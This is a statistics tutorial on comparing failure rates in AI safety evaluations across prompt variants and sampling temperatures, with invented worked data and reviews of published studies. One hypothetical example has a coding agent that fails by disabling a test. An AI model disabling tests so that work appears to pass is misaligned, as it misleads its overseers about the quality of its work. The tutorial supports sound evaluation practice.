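An unconditional exact test must account for the unknown shared failure rate, which Fisher's test eliminates. For each possible rate, it adds up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme as the observed one, whatever their totals, and takes the largest sum as the p-value. The true false-alarm rate therefore cannot exceed the nominal one, whatever the agent's real failure rate.

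The tests differ in how they rank the tables to decide which are "at least as extreme" as the observed one. Barnard's own version, the CSM test, builds the ranking one table at a time, each time adding the table that keeps the p-value lowest, which makes the test powerful but slow. In 1970, R. D. Boschloo proposed ranking the tables by their Fisher p-values. His test rejects the null hypothesis whenever Fisher's does, and sometimes when Fisher's does not, while still keeping the false-positive rate at or below the significance level.

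At temperature 1.0, Boschloo's p-value is 0.035. The largest sum occurs at a shared failure rate of 50%, which is hardly plausible for an agent that failed in 11 of 100 runs. At a shared rate of 11%, the sum is only 0.025. In 1994, Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed searching only the rates inside a very wide confidence interval and adding a small penalty to the p-value for the chance that the interval misses the true rate. According to Fay and Hunsberger, this usually lowers the p-value.

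Unconditional tests can also give counterintuitive results. Fay and Hunsberger describe a two-sided version that gives a p-value of 0.0496 when comparing 5 successes in 9 with 7 in 7. One more observation in the second group raises the p-value above 0.05 whatever its outcome, to 0.051 if it is a success and 0.172 if it is a failure. They advise against choosing a test purely to maximise power, because the search takes more computation and can produce incoherent p-values. Statisticians are still trying to maximise power, for example in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025).

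When a strict guarantee on the false-positive rate isn't needed, Fay and Hunsberger consider the mid-p test a good approximation to the better unconditional tests. They cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and shared rate, in which the false-positive rate of the mid-p test at the 5% level typically stayed within 5% in 90% to 95% of cases. Mid-p is therefore a sensible default for comparing two cells of an evaluation, and Boschloo's test suits decisions that need the guarantee. The evaluator should choose the test before seeing the counts, because running all five tests at temperature 1.0 gives five p-values to pick from, ranging from 0.025 to 0.055.

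### Where the rule of five comes from

Textbooks usually base the choice between the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test on the expected counts. *Statistics decrypted*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the common form of the rule: use Fisher's test if any expected count in a two-by-two table is below 5, or if more than 20% of the expected counts in a larger table are below 5. In 1934, Yates called the number 5 customary and set out to test it. He later traced it to a rule of thumb in Fisher's 1925 textbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*.

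Yates compared the chi-squared test with the exact distribution, using data from a study that attributed crooked teeth in children to bottle-feeding. Of 20 breast-fed children, 4 had normal teeth, compared with 4 of the other 72. The uncorrected chi-squared test found this difference significant at the 5% level. The one-sided probability was 6.5% by the exact test and 5.7% by the chi-squared test with his correction, both above the 2.5% threshold for significance. He concluded that the study had not established its claim.

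Yates found that the size of the expected count mattered less than the symmetry of the distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, the corrected test estimates a tail probability of 2.5% to within half a percentage point with expected counts as low as 3. In the most lopsided cases, the same accuracy requires the smallest expected count to be about 40. Equal numbers of runs under each variant make the distribution symmetric, which is why the corrected and exact p-values in the invented data are close even at temperature 0.3, where the expected count is 1.5.

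At temperature 1.0, the *uncorrected* chi-squared test gives a p-value half of Fisher's, even though the smallest expected count is 5.5 and the table passes the rule of five. Whether this counts against the rule depends on whether the test should be judged only against tables with the same totals. Yates treated Fisher's distribution, which fixes the totals, as correct, and the rule fails here by that standard. The uncorrected test does well if it is judged by its false-alarm rate over all possible totals, even when expected counts are too small to pass the rule. For example, with 50 runs per variant and a shared failure rate of 7%, the expected count is 3.5 and the false-alarm rate is 4.6%.

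This good performance depends on equal numbers of runs. Suppose an evaluator has 500 old runs of variant A and 50 new runs of variant B, with one failure in each batch. The uncorrected chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.044, so variant B's single failure would count as significant evidence against it. The Fisher-Irwin p-value is 0.17. If both variants fail in 0.5% of runs, the chi-squared test gives a false positive in about 8% of such comparisons. The evaluator can spot the problem from the expected counts, since variant B's expected number of failures is only 0.18.

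The rule is probably too strict for larger tables. Yates worked out the exact distribution for a two-by-three table of 30 observations and found that the chi-squared approximation agreed with it reasonably well. When χ² was 6.10, the approximate p-value was 0.047 and the exact one was 0.066. When χ² was 8.11, they were 0.017 and 0.019. In 1984 he wrote that the rule might be conservative for tables with more than one degree of freedom. The table of all six cells breaks the 20% version of the rule, because half of its expected counts are 3.5. But its p-value of 0.003 is far enough below 0.05 that an error of the size Yates found would not change the conclusion.

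### How large is the difference?

A p-value does not show how much worse one prompt is, so the evaluator should also report an interval for the difference. The standard interval from the first section has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. At temperature 0.3, it treats variant A's failure rate as known to be exactly zero.

Robert Newcombe's *hybrid score interval* of 1998 fixes this by combining the two Wilson intervals. Write p for each variant's observed rate, l and u for its Wilson limits, and d for the difference p_B − p_A:

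lower limit = d − √((p_B − l_B)² + (u_A − p_A)²)

upper limit = d + √((u_B − p_B)² + (p_A − l_A)²)

The difference is smallest when B's true rate is near its lower limit and A's is near its upper limit, so the lower limit for the difference uses the distances from the observed rates to those two limits. In the pooled data these distances are 4.3 and 3.7 points, so the lower limit is 10 − √(4.3² + 3.7²) = 4.3 points. The upper limit uses the distances to the other two limits, 6.2 and 1.3 points, and is 10 + √(6.2² + 1.3²) = 16.3 points.

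| B minus A | Difference | Standard interval | Newcombe's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.3 | 6 points | −0.6 to 12.6 | −2.1 to 16.2 |
| T = 0.7 | 10 points | 0.2 to 19.8 | −0.6 to 21.9 |
| T = 1.0 | 14 points | 2.0 to 26.0 | 1.5 to 27.1 |
| All temperatures | 10 points | 4.3 to 15.7 | 4.3 to 16.3 |

The interval at temperature 0.3 is compatible with no difference, but also with deadline pressure adding 16 failures per hundred runs, so Fisher's p-value of 0.242 is not good evidence that deadline pressure has no effect. The pooled row is safe to use because each variant has the same number of runs at every temperature. Otherwise the evaluator would need a stratified method, which compares the variants within each temperature before combining the results.

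Bowyer and colleagues extended their coverage simulation to two models, using the same uniform draws and sample sizes as before. For this purpose, comparing two models is equivalent to comparing two prompts. With few questions, the standard interval for the difference contained the true value far less often than it should.

The interval for the odds ratio came from inverting Fisher's test, which means keeping every odds ratio that the test would not reject. At temperature 0.3 this interval starts at 0.42 and has no upper limit, because variant A had no failures. In the simulation these intervals contained the true odds ratio too often, especially in small samples, so they were wider than necessary. Bayesian intervals with uniform priors came close to the nominal coverage for both measures at every sample size. To compute a Bayesian interval for the difference in failure rates, the evaluator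 draws a few thousand pairs of rates from the two posteriors, calculates the difference for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the differences.

The simulation has the same weakness for rare failures as the one for single rates. The two true rates were 33 points apart on average, a much larger gap than most prompt comparisons involve. The simulation also left out Newcombe's interval, which Bowyer and colleagues describe in a footnote as a better frequentist method that common software libraries lack. The lack of library support is a weak reason to avoid it, because it can be computed from two Wilson intervals with simple arithmetic and a square root.

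A 1969 result by Patricia Altham explains why Fisher's test is so cautious. The test's one-sided p-value equals a Bayesian probability under a pair of extreme priors. For the prompt comparison, one prior puts variant A's failure rate at 100% and the other puts variant B's at 0%, which is the reverse of the difference the evaluator observed. Under these priors, the probability that B is no worse than A at temperature 1.0 is 2.6%, exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value. Under uniform priors, it is 1.4%.

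An interval and a p-value from different methods can contradict each other. At temperature 1.0, Newcombe's interval excludes zero, while Fisher's p-value is just above 0.05. Fay and Hunsberger show that even the Fisher-Irwin test can conflict with its own interval. For 7 events in 262 against 30 in 494, the p-value is 0.04996, but the matching 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.177 to 1.014 and so includes 1. They also found that, by default, the statistics packages R and SAS calculate Fisher's p-value by one method and its interval by another. They recommend a "melded" interval, which always agrees with the doubled one-sided Fisher p-value and can describe a difference in rates as well as an odds ratio. An evaluator who prefers Newcombe's interval can pair it with the mid-p or chi-squared test. Both agree with it about significance at all three temperatures here, though this agreement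 isn't guaranteed in general.

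## Testing whether failures change with temperature

Temperatures have a natural order, unlike prompt variants, so a test that uses this order can detect a weaker effect than one that ignores it. Whether an evaluator should expect failures to rise steadily with temperature depends on how many of the model's choices can lead to a failure.

### When one token decides

Suppose the coding agent fails if it chooses one token and succeeds if it chooses another, and no third token is possible. If z_F and z_S are the scores of the failing and the successful token, the softmax formula gives the odds of failure as

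p / (1 − p) = exp((z_F − z_S) / T)

The log-odds are therefore (z_F − z_S)/T. The odds at temperature T are the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. A failure rate of 10% means odds of 1/9. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 1/81, a rate of 1.2%, and doubling it takes the square root of the odds, 1/3, a rate of 25%.

| Failure rate at T = 1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
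| 10% | 0.07% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 94% | 84% | 77% | 60% |

Raising the temperature moves every failure rate towards 50%, so a failure that occurs in more than half of runs becomes rarer. Most evaluations contain some items with rates above 50% and some with rates below it, and their changes partly cancel in the overall failure rate.

The invented data don't fit the rule if every run at a given temperature has the same chance of failing. Starting from 11% at temperature 1.0, the rule predicts 4.8% at 0.7 and 0.09% at 0.3, but the agent failed in 7% and 3% of runs. A few items with failure rates near 50% could explain the slower decline. Item 1 failed in 7 of 15 runs under variant B, and under the rule an item at exactly 50% would fail equally often at every temperature.

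### Why longer outputs can behave differently

Temperature acts on each token choice separately, and an agent episode can contain thousands of choices. Suppose an episode has 100 points at which the agent could go wrong, each with a probability of 0.1% at T = 1. The chance of at least one failure is then 9.5% at T = 1, 0.01% at T = 0.5, and 96% at T = 2. A single choice with a 9.5% failure rate at T = 1 would instead fail 1.1% of the time at T = 0.5 and 24% of the time at T = 2.

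A failure can also become more common as the temperature falls, even if it happens in fewer than half of runs at temperature 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 the agent picks a risky plan with probability 60%, then disables the test in 60% of the runs that follow that plan, so it fails in 36% of runs. At temperature 0.5, each 60% becomes 69%, and the failure rate rises to 48%. Under greedy decoding, the agent always fails because it takes the more likely option both times.

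Very high temperatures make a model's output incoherent. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5's answers to exam questions rapidly became incoherent above temperature 1.0, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6. In a safety evaluation, the failure rate at such temperatures depends largely on whether the judge counts gibberish as a failure.

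### Testing for a trend

In the invented data, the agent failed 3, 7 and 11 times per 100 runs at temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. If the failure rate were the same at all three temperatures, the expected count would be 7 failures at each. The ordinary chi-squared test gives χ² = 4.92 with two degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.086.

The *Cochran-Armitage trend test*, which William Cochran and Peter Armitage developed in the 1950s, looks only for a steady rise or fall. For each temperature t_i, let x_i be the number of failures and n_i the number of runs. Let t̄ be the average temperature over all runs and p̂ the overall failure rate. The statistic is

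χ² = [Σ x_i (t_i − t̄)]² / [p̂(1 − p̂) Σ n_i (t_i − t̄)²]

Failures at above-average temperatures add to the sum in the numerator, and failures at below-average temperatures subtract from it. The average temperature here is 0.667, so the sum is 3 × (−0.367) + 7 × 0.033 + 11 × 0.333 = 2.80. The denominator is 1.61, and the statistic is 4.88 with one degree of freedom (p = 0.027).

The two statistics are almost equal, but the p-values differ by a factor of three. Of the 4.92 in the ordinary statistic, 4.88 comes from the straight-line rise and only 0.03 from departures from it. The ordinary test has two degrees of freedom, so chance can produce a large χ² through any pattern of differences among the three temperatures, and the 5% cutoff is 5.99. The trend test measures only a straight-line change, so its cutoff is lower, at 3.84. If the true rates were 3%, 7% and 11%, with 100 runs at each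 temperature, the trend test would give a p-value below 0.05 about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for the ordinary test.

The trend test can miss an effect that changes direction. Suppose the 21 failures had been split 4, 13 and 4 across the three temperatures. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.016, but the trend test gives 0.81, because the failures at the lowest and highest temperatures cancel. The examples above show that a rise followed by a fall is possible, so the evaluator should choose the test before seeing the counts. Switching to the trend test because the failures rise would make false alarms more common than the p-value suggests.

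The evaluator also has to choose a scale for temperature. The two-token rule is a reason to use 1/T instead of T, which widens the gap between 0.3 and 0.7. With that scale, the statistic is 4.34 and the p-value is 0.037. The choice rarely matters much when failures rise as evenly with temperature as they do here.

### Comparing prompts within each temperature

When temperature affects failures, an evaluator should compare prompts at the same temperature. The *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test* makes this comparison at each temperature and then combines the results. Like Fisher's test, it takes the total number of failures at each temperature as given. If the wording makes no difference, variant B should have about half of those failures.

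| Temperature | B's failures | Expected | Gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.64 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.47 |
| Sum | 18 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 4.85 |

The variance at each temperature is n_A n_B m(N − m) / (N²(N − 1)), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of runs under each variant, N is their sum and m is the number of failures. The test statistic is the square of the total gap divided by the total variance, or 7.5²/4.85 = 11.6, which gives a p-value of 0.0007 with one degree of freedom.

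None of the Fisher tests at single temperatures was significant at the 0.05 level. The combined test is much stronger because it adds the gaps before squaring the sum, so three modest gaps in the same direction build up to a large total. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel, so if deadline pressure caused failures at high temperature and prevented them at low temperature, the test could easily miss both effects.

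The same approach gives a single odds ratio for all temperatures, the *Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio*. Its numerator is B's failures times A's non-failures, divided by N at each temperature and then summed over temperatures. Its denominator is the same sum with A and B swapped. The ratio is 8.76/1.26, or 7.0, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 24.5. It includes the runs at temperature 0.3, even though the odds ratio at that temperature alone is undefined because variant A had no failures there.

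Pooling over temperature gave almost the same result, χ² = 11.52, because each variant had equal numbers of runs at every temperature. With an unbalanced design, pooling can show a difference between variants where none exists. Suppose variants A and B both have a failure rate of 2% at temperature 0.3 and 10% at 1.0. The evaluator runs A 400 times at 0.3 and 100 times at 1.0, and B 100 times at 0.3 and 400 times at 1.0. If the counts match the true rates exactly, A has 18 failures in 500 runs and B has 42. The pooled chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.001, but the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel statistic is zero because it compares the variants within each temperature.

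An evaluator can also test temperature while holding the prompt fixed. Separate trend tests give p-values of 0.16 for variant A and 0.07 for variant B. Adding the two variants' trends before squaring gives a statistic of 5.04 and a p-value of 0.025. All three tests assume that the 300 runs are independent, although the runs repeat ten items.

### Does the prompt matter more at high temperature?

The chi-squared test for the difference between prompts gives a p-value of 0.025 at temperature 1.0 and 0.079 at 0.3. These results don't show that deadline pressure causes failures at high temperature but not at low temperature, because neither test compares the temperatures. A single failure can also determine whether a p-value falls below 0.05. With 50 runs per variant, 2 failures against 9 gives a p-value of 0.025, while 3 against 9 gives 0.065.

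The evaluator should compare the two gaps directly. Variant B's failure rate is 14 points higher than A's at temperature 1.0 and 6 points higher at 0.3, so the gaps differ by 8 points. Newcombe's rule of squaring and adding the distances to the limits, applied to the two gaps instead of two rates, gives an interval from −8 to 23 points for this difference. The prompt effect could be much larger at temperature 1.0 than at 0.3, or it could be smaller.

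For odds ratios, the *Breslow-Day test* calculates how many failures each variant would have at each temperature if the odds ratio were the same throughout, and compares these with the observed counts. With a common odds ratio of 7.0, variant B would have 2.6, 6.0 and 9.4 of the failures at the three temperatures, and it had 3, 6 and 9. The statistic is 0.58 with two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.75. These data give no reason to think that the odds ratio changes with temperature, but the counts are too small for an accurate p-value, and a test on 21 failures would detect only a very large change.

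### Do failures rise with temperature in practice?

Published experiments have found different effects of temperature on failure rates. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly sampled Gemma 3N E4B, a small open-weight model, on a set of safety prompts. Its failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater then tested four models on 90 other prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and the same Gemma model hardly changed, but GPT-OSS 20B's fell from about 8% to about 3%. Broadwater calculated the intervals for these rates by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for the similarity between runs of the same prompt.

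The fall for GPT-OSS 20B probably has little to do with harmful behaviour. Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and at temperature 0 the model produced gibberish in 6.1% of runs and failed in other ways in only 1.7%. Most of the five-point drop must therefore come from less gibberish. The gibberish may occur because greedy decoding can trap a model in repetitive text. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that failures in the four-model phase increased with temperature. However, it gives no rates, and the temperature comparison in the longer paper contradicts it.

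Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a larger experiment with 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature, giving 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen cautions that the answers at that temperature may have been less coherent, and so less useful to someone with harmful intentions, without the models being any more likely to refuse.

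Experiments on other kinds of task have mostly found that temperature has little effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether models rate a statement as more true after seeing it repeatedly in a simulated news feed. For three open-weight models, the estimated effects of repetition were almost the same at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0. In the older exam study, Renze and Guven tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with ten attempts at each question, and found no significant change in accuracy (p = 0.403).

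The test behind that p-value was a poor choice, though. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes independent groups, but all eleven groups contained the same questions. Models got most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so the differences between questions were much larger than any plausible effect of temperature, and the test treated them as noise. The problem is visible in the results on a 100-question exam, where the test statistic fell below 4 for seven of nine models. If the groups were independent and temperature had no effect, the statistic would average 10 and fall below 4 only about 5% of the time.

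The Kruskal-Wallis test also ignores the order of the temperatures. Renze and Guven observed a gradual but non-significant decline in accuracy for most models, which is the kind of pattern a trend test is good at detecting. A test comparing each question with itself across temperatures might have found an effect, though the small declines suggest a modest one.

### Flip rates and failure rates

Larsen's main measure, the *Safety Stability Index*, is the share of a prompt's runs at a given temperature that received the most common label. It averaged 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1.0. Larsen tested the change with Friedman's test, which ranks the temperatures within each prompt and so removes the differences between prompts that undermined the exam study. The p-value was below 0.001, but the effect was small. Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common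 and 1 when they are identical, was 0.038. Larsen also tracked the *flip rate*, the share of prompts whose label changed at least once across repeated runs. Across the five seeds, it ranged from 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0 and from 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1.0, depending on the model.

Higher temperatures therefore made the models less consistent, but full compliance was least common at the highest temperature. These results are compatible because a flip can go in either direction and doesn't have to involve a harmful response. For example, a change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

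Flip rates also grow with the number of runs. If a prompt fails with probability q, the probability that n independent runs include both a failure and a non-failure is

1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n

A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 23% chance of giving mixed results over five runs, 64% over 20 and 99% over 100. An evaluator therefore cannot compare Larsen's flip rates at single temperatures, which use five runs, with the rates of 18% to 28% over all 20 settings. The share of *pairs* of runs that disagree avoids this problem because its expected value is 2q(1 − q), or 9.5% in this example, however many runs there are. Broadwater's count of prompts with no observed failures also depends on the number of runs. It was lower for every model under repeated sampling than with three runs per prompt, but that would happen even if the model's behaviour were the same.

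Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Larsen compared the texts and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The judge gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 Qwen prompts with identical responses, so at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 were judge errors. The true number is probably higher, because the judge can also be inconsistent about responses that differ slightly. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which likely contributed to these errors. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 such prompts, so an evaluator can't assume that judge noise is the same for every model.

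Larsen also compared the label from a single run of Llama 3.1 8B with the most common label among five runs. The two agreed for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0, and Larsen recommends more runs per prompt at higher temperatures. But the most common label is a poor estimate of the failure rate, because a prompt that produces two harmful responses in five counts as safe even though it failed 40% of the time.

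### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

As the first section explained, lowering the temperature to reduce noise can shift the average score. Miller gives an example in which the average stays the same but the noise does not fall. Suppose a model answers a set of true-or-false questions, and its chance of a correct answer at T = 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the randomness of individual runs. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the randomness of individual runs but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged.

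With one run per question, the total variance is the same at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature doesn't make the average score more precise. It also makes repeated runs useless. With 100 questions and five runs of each at T = 1, the variance per question is 1/12 + 1/30, and the standard error of the average score is 3.4 points. At temperature 0, the standard error is 5 points however many times the evaluator repeats the questions. Instead of lowering the temperature, Miller recommends averaging several runs, or using the model's token probabilities directly when the answer is a single token.

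When failures are rare, a low temperature can reduce the variance of the measured failure rate but make the rate itself wrong. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing on every item at T = 1 because of a single token choice, greedy decoding never produces a failure, so the evaluator would measure a rate of 0% every time.

### When the temperature is fixed

Some models not named in the first section also rule out a temperature comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, software that sends requests to many providers' models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports the temperature setting, and OpenRouter ignores it. GPT-5 nano had a fixed temperature of 1.0 in the study by Bouleimen and colleagues.

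The setting that evaluators can still vary on such models is usually reasoning effort. OpenAI lists four levels for GPT-5: minimal, low, medium and high. These levels are ordered but have no numerical values, so evaluators must assign them arbitrary scores to run a trend test. If the counts of 3, 7 and 11 failures came from low, medium and high effort, scores of 1, 2 and 3 would give a p-value of 0.027, and scores of 1, 2 and 4 would give 0.029.

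Effort levels are not comparable between models. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, especially at the highest levels. The evaluator also has to check that the setting reaches the model. OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, so anyone who used it to compare effort levels on those models before then was measuring one condition several times. No formula predicts whether more reasoning should raise or lower the failure rate, so the ordinary chi-squared test is safer unless the evaluator has a specific reason to expect a steady change.

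## Logistic regression with temperature and mode terms

The trend and Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel tests each examine one setting while holding the other fixed. Logistic regression estimates the effects of prompt and temperature together and predicts a failure rate for every combination of settings. It works with the log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), which statisticians call the *logit*, and writes it as a sum of terms:

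logit(p) = b0 + b1·T + b2·M + b3·T·M

T is the temperature, and M is 0 for variant A and 1 for variant B. The intercept b0 is the log-odds of failure under A at temperature 0. The slope b1 is the change in log-odds per unit of temperature under A, and b2 is the change in log-odds from A to B at temperature 0. The *interaction* b3 is B's slope minus A's. Leaving it out gives the *additive* model, in which switching from A to B changes the log-odds by the same amount at every temperature. The model uses log-odds because they can take any value, whereas a straight line for the failure rate would eventually go below 0% or above 100%.

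### Fitting and testing the coefficients

Software usually fits the coefficients by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. A cell with x failures in n runs and log-odds η contributes x·η − n·ln(1 + e^η) to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, and the software searches for the coefficients that maximize the sum over all cells. For the additive model, the fitted rates then match three totals in the data exactly: the 21 failures overall, the 18 under variant B, and the sum of the temperatures of the failing runs, 16.8.

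| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | Wald p-value | Likelihood-ratio p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −5.38 | 0.95 | | |
| Temperature | 2.01 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Variant B | 1.93 | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |

The *Wald test* divides a coefficient by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. The *likelihood-ratio test* refits the model without the term and doubles the drop in log-likelihood. Removing the prompt lowers the log-likelihood from −67.06 to −73.51, so the statistic is 12.9, with one degree of freedom because the smaller model has one fewer coefficient. All these figures assume that the 300 runs are independent, an assumption relaxed by the random effects for items in the next section.

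When failures are rare, the Wald statistic can shrink as the evidence for a difference grows. Suppose variant B failed in 25 of 50 runs. The Wald statistic for the prompt would be 4.17 if variant A failed in 3 of 50 runs, 4.10 if it failed in 2, and 3.71 if it failed in 1. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026), a paper on diagnosing such problems in software, connects this behaviour with the Hauck-Donner effect. The likelihood-ratio test doesn't have this weakness and is the better default for small counts.

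Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The prompt's odds ratio is e^1.93, or 6.9, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 24, almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel result. The temperature coefficient is for a one-unit change, which is wider than the range the experiment covered. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 multiplies the odds by e^(0.7 × 2.01), or about 4.1, with an interval from 1.2 to 14.

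The interval for the prompt is wide mainly because variant A failed only three times. The variance of a log odds ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the counts, and 1/3 is by far the largest term. Unlimited extra runs of variant B would lower the standard error only from 0.64 to 0.58.

With more than two modes, the evaluator picks one as the reference and gives each of the others its own 0-or-1 variable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable (2025)* used this coding for five language models, with Llama-70B as the reference. The coefficient was 0.432 for Llama-8B and −1.145 for GPT-4o, where higher values mean more errors. To compare those two models, the evaluator subtracts the first coefficient from the second. The difference is −1.577, so GPT-4o's odds of an error were about a fifth of Llama-8B's. Changing the reference changes the coefficients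 but not the fitted rates. To test whether mode matters at all, the evaluator uses a likelihood-ratio test to compare the fits with and without the full set of mode variables.

### From odds back to failure rates

The odds are e raised to the power of the log-odds, and the rate is the odds divided by one plus the odds. For variant A at temperature 1.0, the log-odds are −5.38 + 2.01 = −3.37, so the odds are 0.034 and the rate is 3.3%.

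| | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, observed | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Variant A, fitted | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Variant B, observed | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Variant B, fitted | 5.5% | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Fitted odds ratio | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Fitted risk difference | 4.6 points | 9.6 points | 15.8 points |

The fitted gap between the prompts more than triples even though the additive model contains no interaction. A small change in the log-odds changes the rate by p(1 − p) times as much, so a given shift moves a rate of 10% about nine times as far as a rate of 1%. Higher temperature raises the baseline, so the same prompt effect produces more extra failures. The gap can also stay constant while the odds ratio changes. If a prompt raises failures from 1% to 11% at one temperature and from 10% to 20% at another, the gap is 10 points both times, but the odds ratio falls from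 12.2 to 2.25.

Whether deadline pressure matters more at high temperature depends on whether its effect is measured in percentage points or as an odds ratio. Percentage points suit decisions about deployment, while an odds ratio is more useful for predicting the effect on agents or tasks with a different baseline failure rate, provided that the ratio stays roughly constant across the conditions tested. If the prompt causes failures at one temperature and prevents them at another, prompt and temperature interact on every scale.

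In the additive model, the fitted gap grows by 11 points between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 22 points. The direct comparison in the previous section gave an interval of −8 to 23 points. The narrower interval depends on assuming a constant odds ratio, which is very hard to check with these data.

Odds ratios also change when an evaluator adds terms to a regression, even in a balanced experiment. Suppose a prompt raises failures from 10% to 50% on easy items and from 50% to 90% on hard ones. The odds ratio is 9 for each kind of item, but pooling equal numbers of both gives failure rates of 30% and 70%, and an odds ratio of 5.4. The risk difference is 40 percentage points for each kind of item and for the pooled data.

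In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 language models harmful workplace requests and the software tools to carry them out. Replacing a system prompt that stressed ethics with a neutral one raised the harmful-action rate from 2.76% to 13.64%. This is about a fivefold increase, with an unadjusted odds ratio of 5.6. The regression, which adjusts for language model, language, request category and social pressure, gives an odds ratio of 11.47 (95% interval 6.54 to 20.10). Both odds ratios are valid, but the adjusted one compares odds within a given model and type of request. Interpreting it as eleven times as many harmful actions would overstate the increase by about a factor of two.

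An average effect in percentage points is useful alongside the coefficients. To compute it, the evaluator predicts every run's failure rate under variant A and under variant B, then averages the differences. In the invented data the average is 10.0 points, which equals the observed gap because the fitted totals match the observed ones. The regression table in the study of warm language models gives both figures. Training for warmth has a coefficient of 0.427 (an odds ratio of 1.5) and an average effect of 7.43 more errors per hundred answers.

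### Why these data cannot show an interaction

Adding the interaction term gives each variant its own slope. The slopes are 4.00 for A and 1.75 for B, so the interaction is −2.26. Its standard error is 3.4, larger than the temperature slope in the additive model, and is still 2.6 when calculated from the additive model's fitted rates. The likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of 0.46.

That p-value is very weak evidence for a constant odds ratio. The 95% interval for the interaction runs from −8.8 to 4.3, so the data are compatible with a prompt odds ratio at temperature 1.0 anywhere from almost 500 times smaller to 20 times larger than at 0.3. With this standard error, the odds ratio would have to change about a hundredfold over that range for the Wald test to be significant. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization (2026)* made a similar calculation after finding no clear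 effect of temperature on how consistently a Claude model's choices followed expected utility. Its design could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 units or more, while the estimated slope for GPT-4o in another part of the study was about 25.

Adding the interaction also changes what the other coefficients mean. The coefficient for variant B now describes the gap at temperature 0, which the evaluator didn't test. It becomes 3.84 with a standard error of 3.04, and its Wald p-value rises to 0.21, but this doesn't mean the prompt effect has disappeared. If the evaluator subtracts 0.7 from every temperature before fitting, the coefficient describes the gap at 0.7 instead, and is 2.26 with a standard error of 0.90 (p = 0.01).

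In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 25 language models and 313 people to interpret "if" sentences. In their final regression, the coefficient for being a language model (0.13, p = 0.54) compares models with people only on the control items, the reference level, where it shows no significant difference. On the experimental items, which require reading beyond the literal meaning, the interaction term adds −3.19 to this coefficient, so the models' odds of giving the expected answer are about 21 times lower than people's.

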